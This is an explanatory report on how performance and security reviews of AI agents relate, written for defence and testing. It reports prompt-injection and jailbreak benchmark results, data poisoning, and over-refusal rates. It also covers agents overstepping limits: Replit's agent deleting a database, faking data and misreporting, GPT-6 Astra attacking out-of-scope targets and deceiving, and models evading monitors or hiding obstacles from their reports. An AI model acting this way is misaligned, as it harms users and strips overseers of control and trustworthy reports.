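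Some safeguards can enforce correctness directly. The payment tool could compare the delivery date with today's date and block any refund after day 30, whatever the model decided. That would stop late refunds if the person who wrote the rule had read the policy correctly. If the rule repeated Version B's misreading, the tool would block refunds that customers were owed, so the rule also needs testing against correct answers. Such a rule can cover only the parts of the policy that fit in a simple formula, which excludes deciding whether a photograph shows a manufacturing defect or ordinary wear.

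Human approval is the most general of these protections. Walsh relied on it when he said that FDA work passes through several layers of people, and the agency says that its experts verify Elsa's output. If they do, an invented study in a draft should rarely reach a final decision. How rarely depends on how often Elsa invents studies and how often reviewers miss them, and secure hosting doesn't determine either rate. Checking also takes time, so an agency that doesn't know the error rate can't tell whether the tool saves work overall.

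Managing alerts from the new Epic model raises a similar problem. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silences further alerts about a patient for eight hours after each one. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but they point out that silencing "cannot improve alert accuracy".

Limits on damage may be nearly enough where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. If Elsa garbles the notes of a meeting, someone who was there can correct them, so the FDA hardly needs a precise error rate for that task. Mistakes in a summary of a 20-page drug study are harder to spot, because a reader has to read the study to find out what the summary left out.

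## Do better-performing systems resist attack better, and what do defences cost?

Good performance might be a clue that an AI agent also resists attack, but the evidence is mixed. A developer's newer models often improve on both counts, yet attacks can succeed several times as often on one model as on another that completes just as many tasks. A retailer choosing between two models therefore can't assume that the better performer is also more secure. Defences also prevent agents from completing some useful work, and how much depends heavily on what the defences restrict.

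### Three measurements on the same tasks

To compare performance with resistance, testers give an agent a set of tasks and run them both with and without an attack planted in the material the agent reads. This produces three numbers:

- *Task success without attack* is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- *Task success under attack* is the share it still completes when the material contains an attack.
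- *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

*AgentDojo* (2024), a test from researchers at ETH Zurich, made this kind of measurement common. Its first version had 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases, set in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. Each security test case pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's task, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), a program then checks the simulated accounts to see, for example, whether an email was sent or money was transferred, so the scoring doesn't rely on a language model's judgment.

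AgentDojo also checks whether the agent can carry out the attacker's task when a user directly asks for it. Without that check, an agent that can't make bank transfers would look secure against attacks that try to steal money.

Some invented figures for 100 tasks show how the three numbers work together:

| Invented agent | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
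|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85 | 60 | 40% |
| Defended | 75 | 72 | 5% |

The defence stops seven in eight of the attacks that would have worked, but the agent loses ten completed tasks out of 85 when there is no attack. Under attack, the defended agent completes more tasks than the undefended one. Overall, the defence would increase the number of completed tasks only if more than about 45% of tasks came with an attack. The better reason to accept it is the harm it prevents, which the retailer has to weigh against the lost work when deciding whether to deploy.

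None of these numbers is enough on its own. An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, and an agent that answers the customer's question about a late parcel still counts as completing its task under attack even if it also pays the thief.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI scores capability and security separately, so its evaluations are useful for checking whether the two are linked. In September 2025, it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four US models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

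In CAISI's tests, the best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cyber security. The US models also resisted attack better. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models.

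The better-performing group was also more secure. Among DeepSeek's models, however, V3.1 performed best, but R1-0528 was the most secure. The two groups also differed in many ways besides capability, including who trained them and how much effort went into safeguards, so the comparison can't show that greater capability made the models more resistant to attack.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the evaluation a political hit piece and says it found no backdoors, spyware or data theft. The announcement was openly political, quoting the US commerce secretary on "American vs. adversary AI". But the absence of a backdoor doesn't refute the hijacking result, which concerns what outsiders can make the model do. Tom's Hardware more usefully points out that CAISI developed some of the tests itself and that other benchmarks might give different results.

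CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation covered only capability and cost, with no hijacking or jailbreak results. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier, on a par with GPT-5. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had put it roughly level with models only two months old. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other languages, V4 Pro scored 44%, while Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found V4 Pro's safeguards against harmful requests brittle.

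Better performance again went with better resistance to attack in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) when it was released. CAISI ran it as an office agent and planted attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination of model, route and malicious task, CAISI used whichever of 31 public attacks had worked best on a separate set of practice cases. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated attacker that searched for new attacks had more success, but GLM-5.2 resisted it for longer than the other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed US models.

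Those other open-weight models included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. In CAISI's capability table, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro score within about two points of each other on all seven benchmarks in software, science and mathematics. If the retailer had chosen between them on those scores, it would not have known that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack.

CAISI's capability and security scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are hard to compare because the models were set up differently for each test. CAISI measured capability with the system-level safeguards switched off, to find the most the models could do, and security with the safeguards on, as the public gets them. Each choice suits its own question, but the scores then reflect any security the safeguards add and not any capability they remove. The open-weight models had no extra safeguards in either test, so part of the US lead in security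 may come from the software around the models.

### What developers report about their own models

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has the most complete set of joint measurements, with all three numbers for the developer's own model, Beam, and ten others. It also shows how a defence changed each model's attack success rate and the share of tasks it completed when not under attack. The results are self-reported, but they don't look like advertising, since five of the others resisted the attacks better than Beam in both tests.

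The tests, MirrorDojo and MirrorDyn, run the tasks of AgentDojo and a later benchmark, AgentDyn, in Reflection's own agent software. Every attack used the same message, written to look as if it came from the user, which asked the agent to complete the attacker's goal first. The table shows the MirrorDojo results for seven of the models. Its last two columns show the effect of the defence, a short set of instructions telling the agent to ignore orders it finds in tool outputs.

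| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate | Attack success rate with defence | Change in tasks completed, no attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Muse Glimmer | 89.7% | 85.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | −5.2 |
| Beam | 87.6% | 86.9% | 3.1% | 0.3% | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.6% | 67.5% | 17.9% | 0.5% | +2.0 |
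| Inkling 1T | 83.5% | 51.2% | 43.4% | 1.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.3% | 62.9% | 32.5% | 5.2% | −1.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 60.8% | 50.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | −4.1 |

The better-performing models appear to resist attack better, but the strength of this relationship depends heavily on one exception, Nemotron. Reflection explains that Nemotron completes few tasks even without an attack, so its low attack success rate is partly due to a failure to act at all. Calculated from Reflection's figures, the correlation between task success and attack success on MirrorDojo is −0.31 for all 11 models and −0.84 without Nemotron, where −1 would be a perfect linear decrease and 0 would be no linear relationship.

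On MirrorDyn, the same calculation gives a correlation of −0.02 with Nemotron and −0.44 without it, and the latter could easily be chance with only ten models. When not under attack, Beam, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash each completed 83.3% of the MirrorDyn tasks, but 3.6%, 2.3% and 10.0% of attacks succeeded against them, respectively. Muse Glimmer was almost level with Beam on MirrorDojo, but 17.0% of attacks succeeded against it.

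MirrorDyn also shows why testers shouldn't infer security from task success under attack. Inkling completed 76.7% of tasks without an attack and 75.0% with one, so its users would hardly have noticed a difference. But attackers achieved their goal in 45.4% of the attacked runs.

Anthropic's reports on its own models support the more hopeful view, that better-performing systems resist attack better. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes gains over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and long office tasks. In Gray Swan's prompt injection test, according to The Decoder, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Performance and resistance improved together, but a comparison of two models from one developer can't show whether one improvement helped the other or the developer simply worked on both.

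Comparing documents from different developers is much harder. VentureBeat compared several and found that Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 for prompt injection in four settings and showed how some results changed with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks that arrive through connected services, and Google published no injection test for Gemini 3.x. Results can also vary within one document. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly through chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content. The result for tools and outside content is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

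### The older trade-off between accuracy and robustness

The idea that security reduces performance has a mathematical basis in research on image classifiers. Attackers can fool these classifiers by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that in a fairly simple setting, a classifier can't both have the highest accuracy on ordinary images and withstand such changes. They argued that classifiers that withstand the changes learn different features from standard ones.

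An invented example shows how making a system resist attack can reduce its accuracy. Suppose a program sorts pictures of cats and dogs. The shape of the ears gives the right answer 90% of the time, and an attacker can't change it without anyone noticing. Hundreds of faint patterns in the fur together give the right answer 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse them all invisibly. A program that relies on the fur is right 99% of the time on ordinary pictures and 1% of the time under attack. One that relies on the ears is right 90% of the time in both cases, so it resists the attack but is nine percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures.

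*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar pattern in 18 real classifiers. By one of its fitted formulas, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% roughly halves the pixel change an attacker needs. A model sensitive enough to tell similar breeds of dog apart is also easier to push from one answer to another. But according to *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), making a model robust to attack may raise its accuracy when there is little training data, and is likely to lower it when there is a lot.

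None of this necessarily carries over to agents. The classifier had to give up information that helped it classify, whereas an agent asked to summarise some emails can ignore an instruction in one of them to forward a security code without doing the task any worse.

### What defences cost an agent

Reflection's results suggest that a simple defence can cause very little loss in performance. Averaged over the 11 models, the added instructions reduced task success without attack by 1.2 points on MirrorDojo and 0.3 points on MirrorDyn. Much of this change is probably noise, because one task is worth about a point on MirrorDojo and 1.7 on MirrorDyn, and several models did slightly better with the instructions than without them. Under attack, Beam completed more MirrorDojo tasks with the defence (88.6%) than without it (86.9%).

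The defence's benefit is less certain than its drawbacks. The success rate of attacks on Inkling fell from 43.4% to 1.1%, but every attack used the same message, and the defence describes almost exactly that kind of trick. Reflection says the results don't measure robustness to attackers who adapt. It also commissioned Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated program that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts at prompt injection rarely worked, but in the group of tests that included prompt injection, the program eventually succeeded in most scenarios. Gray Swan used different agent software, so its results are weak evidence about Reflection's added instructions.

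These tests also assume that the agent can trust its user and that attacks arrive outside the user's message. Reflection's defence tells the agent to treat the user's request as "the only trusted source of intent". The refund agent can't follow that rule so easily, because customers and thieves write to the same inbox. It has to grant some strangers' requests and refuse others, so a defence that lowered Beam's score by one point could reduce the performance of the retailer's agent by more.

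It helps to classify defences by what they restrict, since that largely determines what they cost. For the invented refund agent, the main options are:

| What the defence restricts | Example | Useful work it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads | A filter holds back emails that look like attacks | Honest emails with unusual wording wait for a person |
| What the agent treats as an instruction | Training, or added instructions like Reflection's | The agent ignores some legitimate requests |
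| What the agent can do | The payment tool can't pay a new card | Customers whose old card has expired need help from staff |
| What can influence an action | The order database, not the email, supplies the amount and the card | The agent can't handle cases in which the database is wrong |
| What happens without a person | Staff approve refunds above 50 pounds | Customers wait, and staff spend time on approvals |

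The first two defences try to stop attackers from misleading the model, so their success depends on how inventive the attackers are. The protection can be partial. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface reduced attackers' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The other three defences limit what a misled model can do. Dziemian and colleagues recommend this approach because some attacks worked on many models with hardly any change. The disruption it causes is also easier to predict. The retailer can count how many of last year's refunds went to a new card, but it can't look up how often a filter will misread an honest email.

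### Requests that the agent wrongly refuses

A filter trained to spot hidden instructions could easily block a customer's honest email, such as "Please ignore my last email and refund the blue coat instead." Suppose one email in 1,000 is an attack, and the filter catches 95% of attacks but also blocks 2% of honest emails. At 500 emails a day, it would block about ten honest emails a day and catch an attack roughly every other day. Only about one in 22 blocked emails would be an attack.

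Evaluators often measure wrongful refusals with a different kind of request, in which the user might want help with something harmful. Reflection obtained human-written test requests from three outside companies, at four levels from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Beam refused or redirected 94.7% of the clearly harmful requests, but it complied with only 87.7% of the clearly harmless ones and 70.8% of those on sensitive subjects that it should have answered, perhaps with some care.

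Those requests all came from areas close to some harm. On a sample of 100,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, Beam refused 2.3% and redirected 1.1%, and some of those refusals and redirections may have been justified. Which result matters depends on the operational profile. A clothing retailer could expect rates similar to those on the chatbot sample, while a pharmacy whose customers ask about overdoses would receive many more requests close to harm.

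Making a model better at refusing harmful requests can also make it wrongly refuse more legitimate ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor. In cyber-related coding tests, it refused malicious requests much more reliably, but it also wrongly refused more legitimate requests.

An agent that often refuses requests isn't necessarily hard to hijack. In Reflection's tests, GPT-OSS-120B refused 4.3% of the ordinary chatbot prompts, the most of the 13 models compared, but still followed 32.5% of the hidden instructions on MirrorDojo. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 1.7% of the prompts and followed none of the hidden instructions. Refusing a user's harmful request requires a different skill from noticing that an instruction didn't come from the user, and training can improve one without the other.

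### Why the studies disagree

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed gives the best evidence against using performance as a guide to attack resistance. They compared the 13 models' attack success rates with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31 and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

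This doesn't rule out a relation. With only 13 models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction for the usual test to distinguish it from chance. There were also signs of one within model families. Opus 4.5 was the most capable of Anthropic's models, and attackers succeeded against it 0.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. When the researchers later reran a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. They concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its raw capability.

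Some of the disagreement comes from how the tests define performance. Science questions measure knowledge and reasoning, while Reflection counted completed tasks in the same simulated accounts that the attacks targeted. A model that keeps track of what its user wants through a long task might well be better at ignoring a distraction, and science questions don't measure that ability to keep track.

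The attacks also differ, because the competitors could keep changing theirs while Reflection used one fixed message. On MirrorDojo, that message succeeded less than 1% of the time against five of the 11 models, so the test barely distinguished those five. A very weak model can also seem secure because it can't complete the attacker's task, as Nemotron's results partly show. A study that includes many weak models, or uses only old attacks, could therefore find almost any relation between performance and security.

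A retailer that upgrades to a newer model from the same developer has some reason to hope for better resistance to attack. If it switches developers, results from recent adaptive attacks are a better guide than benchmark scores. Either way, it would have to repeat all three measurements on its own agent, because Muse Glimmer's attack success rate rose from 3% to 17% when only the set of tasks and attacks changed.

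## What can both reviews miss?

Some problems belong to both reviews, so each team can assume that the other is testing for them. Both reviews can also miss problems that involve no attacker and don't stop the system from doing its job. The most serious of these is an agent completing its task by doing something it had no permission to do. Developers and testers reported several such cases in 2026.

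### Problems that each team may leave to the other

Suppose the retailer trains the refund agent on last year's emails, and someone has slipped false examples into them. As a result, the agent makes bad decisions on one kind of request. The performance reviewers may blame the errors on ordinary training problems, while the security reviewers may never look at accuracy.

To find the damage, the performance reviewers need test cases whose correct answers come from outside the training data, and separate results for each kind of request. The security reviewers need a record of where each training example came from and who could have changed it. If the false examples affect only emails that contain a certain phrase, test emails without that phrase won't reveal the problem, and the record may be the only clue. Experts could also recheck a random sample of the training examples. With a sample of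 300, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false example if 1% were false, but only a 26% chance if 0.1% were. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that poisoning may be easier than people had believed.

Overload also concerns both teams. If the refund agent handles one email at a time and spends 30 seconds on each, it can get through 2,880 a day, enough for a busy December day of 1,500. But if an email with long attachments takes ten minutes, 144 of them would occupy the agent for 24 hours. A load test with typical emails would miss this. The performance reviewers need response times at the expected peak. The security reviewers need to know how long the agent can take to process an outsider's email, how many emails the retailer accepts from one sender, and what the agent does with refunds when it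 falls behind.

Both reviews can also miss strange inputs that could be accidental or hostile. For example, a customer might forward an old conversation in which a member of staff approved a refund for a different order to a new card. A thief could forge the same email. Performance testers may drop it from their sample because it looks like an attack, and security testers may ignore it because it came from a real customer. Performance reviewers need to know how often honest customers send such emails and what the right response is. Security reviewers need to know whether an outsider can produce one at will and what that person would gain. The simplest solution is to put doubtful cases in both sets of tests, since paying the wrong card is a fault whatever the sender intended.

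### When an agent succeeds without permission

In an invented example, a customer is owed 30 pounds, but her card has expired and the payment tool can't pay a new one. The refund agent comes across a staff member's login and uses it to send the refund to her new card. She promptly receives the right amount, so a performance test that compares the final payment with the correct one records a success. The security review can miss the problem too, because none of the attackers in the retailer's threat model was involved.

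This is a security failure under Avižienis and colleagues' definition, because the agent's access was unauthorised, but not under the Brookings definition, because no adversary caused it. Pan and colleagues would record it as a performance failure, as they did for the airline agent that skipped its identity check. Either review could therefore cover the case if someone has written down what the agent is allowed to do and the reviewers check its actions as well as the outcome.

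In its cyber security evaluations, AISI counts an attempt as cheating if the model takes an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach its goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. Those tests are difficult and involve breaking into computers, so the figure can't be applied to customer service. It does show that cheating is common enough for ordinary-sized tests to detect, at least in that kind of work.

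### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building software with Replit's coding agent. The agent ignored his instruction not to change any code, deleted a live database and made up data that hid the error, according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, though the OECD's record calls the loss permanent.

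This happened in live use, but either review could have caught the weakness beforehand. A performance review that only checked whether the agent's code worked would have missed it. But reviewers could have told the agent to change nothing, given it a task that encouraged changes, and counted any change as a failure. They could also have compared its reports with what it had done.

A security assessor applying the principle of least privilege would have asked why an agent used for development could delete live data, without needing to predict the agent's behaviour. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from live ones, improved its systems for restoring data, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Tom's Hardware reports that Masad also promised a code freeze that would hold. Lemkin's freeze had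 been an instruction, which the agent could disregard. An agent with no access to the live database can't delete it, even if it ignores or misreads its instructions.

### Simulated attacks that nobody requested

AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release provide a clearer case of an agent going too far in pursuit of its task. AISI gave the model difficult simulated security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of all its actions, so it could not reach any real system. AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, programs that detect and block this kind of activity.

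In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people install) against simulated targets outside its assignment. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive the simulated developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews.

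No outsider had told Astra to do any of this. A security review that tested only whether outsiders could hijack the model would not have covered this behavior, and a performance test that scored only whether the model solved the challenge could have counted some of these runs as successes.

The result depends heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a few weeks before AISI's own post, gives earlier figures from AISI's evaluation. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they more explicitly ruled it out, Astra attacked in two of 500, which puts the 95% upper bound on the attack rate at about 1.3%.

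Astra also often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A retailer that relies on its agent to seek approval should also test what the agent does when it gets no reply or an out-of-office message.

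AISI thinks the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently as a result. If it attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. But according to the system card, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope in earlier incidents. A model's statement that its targets are fake is therefore little reassurance.

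OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round:

| Test of unauthorised behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get past an automatic reviewer that had refused an action (OpenAI) | 5% | 0% |
| Sought another way to do the task after a warning or denial of access (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked planted systems outside a very difficult security task (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
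| Caused a harmful or unauthorised outcome in office work, with the default confirmation rules (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack in simulation (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

These results may be consistent. OpenAI counted substantial attacks on the planted systems whether or not they succeeded, while AISI's headline figure includes only completed attacks, which require skill as well as a tendency to attempt them. A more capable model could score worse on AISI's test partly because it completes more of the attacks it attempts. This can't fully explain the difference, since AISI also found more unsanctioned activity of other kinds. The tests also put the models in different situations, and OpenAI warns that its planted systems provide limited evidence about anything else.

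The office tests are the closest to the refund agent's work. They had no outside attacker, but OpenAI deliberately made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated. Without rules on when to ask the user for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. With the rules, it did so in 7.4%. Astra did so in 6.8% without the rules and 4.3% with them. Since OpenAI chose difficult cases, the retailer shouldn't expect its agent to make unauthorised payments that often, but it has good reason to test for them.

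### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes carried on without asking the user, or used outside tools and services when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done.

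*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work. Neither account gives a failure rate or OpenAI's limit, so outsiders can't judge how far short the model fell.

GPT-6.1 Astra would have looked like an upgrade if judged only by completed tasks. Some of the improvement and some of the trouble may have had the same source. OpenAI had reduced what it calls model laziness, where a model stops before finishing a task, and Jain described a difficult balance between pushing through obstacles and staying within scope. An agent that treats a missing permission as one more obstacle will finish more tasks than one that stops to ask. Performance reviewers who reward completion without checking whether the agent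 was authorized to act could therefore prefer the worse agent.

Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the model behaved much like the original GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Such omissions matter to any organisation that checks an agent's work by reading the agent's own summary.

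### Reviewing the test environment

Testing for such behaviour can itself cause harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during the company's cyber security evaluations. According to Help Net Security, a misconfiguration had left a third party's testing environment connected to the open internet.

The models were meant to attack a test target, and the environment should have kept them from reaching real organisations. A security review of the environment could have covered this before any model ran. Reviewers would have mapped the boundary, as they would for a product, and checked whether anything inside could connect to the outside. Product reviewers mostly worry about outsiders getting in, but the threat model here also has to include what the system under test could do to outsiders.

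AISI had a similar incident that month without that kind of misconfiguration. On 28 July, while AISI was comparing two simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs, its staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI eventually documented 19 unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

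AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work more as a human attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack and named several systems they couldn't. But OpenAI notes that AISI did not tell them how they could use the open internet, and AISI identified this omission as a possible contributing cause. Willison, who writes about software and AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the disabled classifiers. The criticism is fair, though AISI had a reason for both choices. A test without internet access or with the classifiers on would have been safer but revealed less about what the models could do.

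AISI has since changed its evaluation procedures, and it ran a later exercise called Zero Energy with the internet off. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that this time a setup error gave the models more access to the simulated company's internal systems than AISI had intended. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that weren't interrupted. The error put nobody outside at risk, but it changed what the test measured. The results apply to an attacker who is already inside the network, and AISI can't use them to show that the models could have got in.

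A test environment can also reveal who is running the test. In April 2026 AISI reported that the open-source agent OpenClaw, running in an isolated test environment, had identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. This is a breach of privacy, and a model that can recognise its testers may also behave differently for them.

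The retailer's test environment needs less elaborate protection. Its 3,000 test emails contain real names and addresses, so the retailer should protect them as it would live data. If someone accidentally connected the test to the real payment tool, 3,000 refunds averaging 30 pounds each would cost 90,000 pounds. A simulated payment tool would prevent that and let the reviewers see what the agent tries to pay. They should also check that the environment contains no working passwords, that it can't send email to real customers, and that someone can stop the test.

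### Who should test for unauthorised behaviour?

One option is to treat the agent as an insider threat. Companies already guard against employees misusing the access their jobs require. They limit that access, require a colleague's approval for large payments and keep logs that the employee can't edit. OpenAI takes a broadly similar approach, arguing that safeguards for a model as capable as Astra must cover both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model.

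These measures work even if nobody knows why the agent overstepped. Replit's separation of databases protects customers from a confused agent, a hijacked one and an angry engineer. But the refund agent must be able to pay refunds. Limits on its permissions cap the damage but can't stop it from misusing a payment it is allowed to make, so the security team then depends on monitoring. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks when researchers instructed it to try. An insider-threat review also doesn't measure how often an agent oversteps, so it can't help the retailer choose between two agents with identical permissions.

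Reviewers could measure how often the agent does something unauthorised by counting each case as a performance failure. The retailer would write down what the agent may do, and its reviewers would fail any test run in which the agent went further, even if the customer got the right refund. They would only need to record every action and change how they judge the outcome. They should set a separate limit for unauthorised behaviour, because a combined failure rate could hide it, just as it could hide successful attacks.

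Serious cases can be rare in ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra and found 34 instances (0.063%) of behaviour that users would probably object to strongly, such as deleting stored data without approval. At that rate, a review of 3,000 tasks would have a 15% chance of finding none. Reviewers therefore need tasks designed to elicit such behaviour, but the failure rate on those tasks can't be used to predict the rate in ordinary use.

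That is the best argument for a separate, third review of alignment, which tests whether a system follows the goals and limits people intended for it. Developers and government testers already run such evaluations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help with the research. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use models like Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that poor results on scope and reporting can stop a release despite gains in capability.

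A third review could also create a gap if the other two teams stopped checking permissions and actions because of it. AISI is examining its own incident from both a cyber security and an alignment perspective, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). That seems right, because better containment and better-behaved models would each have reduced the harm.

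A separate review makes most sense for a developer, whose model will work in thousands of settings with different permissions. The retailer could probably manage without one if its security reviewers check what the refund agent can do and its performance reviewers check whether it stays within its authority. Both teams would need to use the same document listing the agent's permitted actions.

A clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one, whoever runs the tests. Apollo Research, an outside tester, had three days with Astra and found that at the highest reasoning setting, the model's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. The retailer should therefore also check real cases after launch. When its staff sample closed requests to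 see whether each refund was right, they can also check the log for anything the agent did without permission.

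## How do US government bodies keep the two reviews apart?

The US military and civilian agencies both use one process to decide whether a system is secure enough to run and another to find out whether it works. The military's rules are more explicit, stating that one kind of review can't replace another. Since January 2026, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has been trying to speed up every stage so that its staff can use the latest AI models. Critics say it has too few people to check whether those models work.

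### Three layers of military review

A new military system normally goes through a security authorization, cyber developmental testing and operational testing.

For the security authorization, an authorizing official decides whether to accept the risks of connecting the system to a military network. If the official accepts them, the system receives an authorization to operate, sometimes with conditions. The official can also grant a narrower authorization, such as an interim one that covers only testing.

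Cyber developmental testing happens while engineers are still building or changing the system. Testers attack it, the engineers fix what the testers find, and the testers try again.

In operational testing, the system's intended users operate it in realistic conditions. Testers judge its *effectiveness* (whether users can accomplish their mission with it), *suitability* (whether users can operate, maintain and depend on it) and *survivability* (whether it keeps working under enemy attack). For weapons, they also judge lethality.

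Suppose that the army adapted the invented refund agent to pay soldiers' travel claims. The three layers would look for different things:

| Layer | Question | What reviewers of the invented agent would check |
|---|---|---|
| Security authorization | Is the risk of running it on this network acceptable? | Whether it has its own account, encrypted connections, full logs and a list of open risks |
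| Cyber developmental testing | Can an attacker misuse or disable it, and can it recover? | Whether a hidden line in a claim triggers a payment, and how quickly clerks notice |
| Operational testing | Can soldiers and clerks rely on it in real conditions? | How many ordinary claims it decides correctly, and whether clerks catch its mistakes |

Version A would probably fail cyber testing, when someone hides an instruction in a claim. Version B could pass the first two layers and then fail operational testing because it misreads the rules on ordinary claims.

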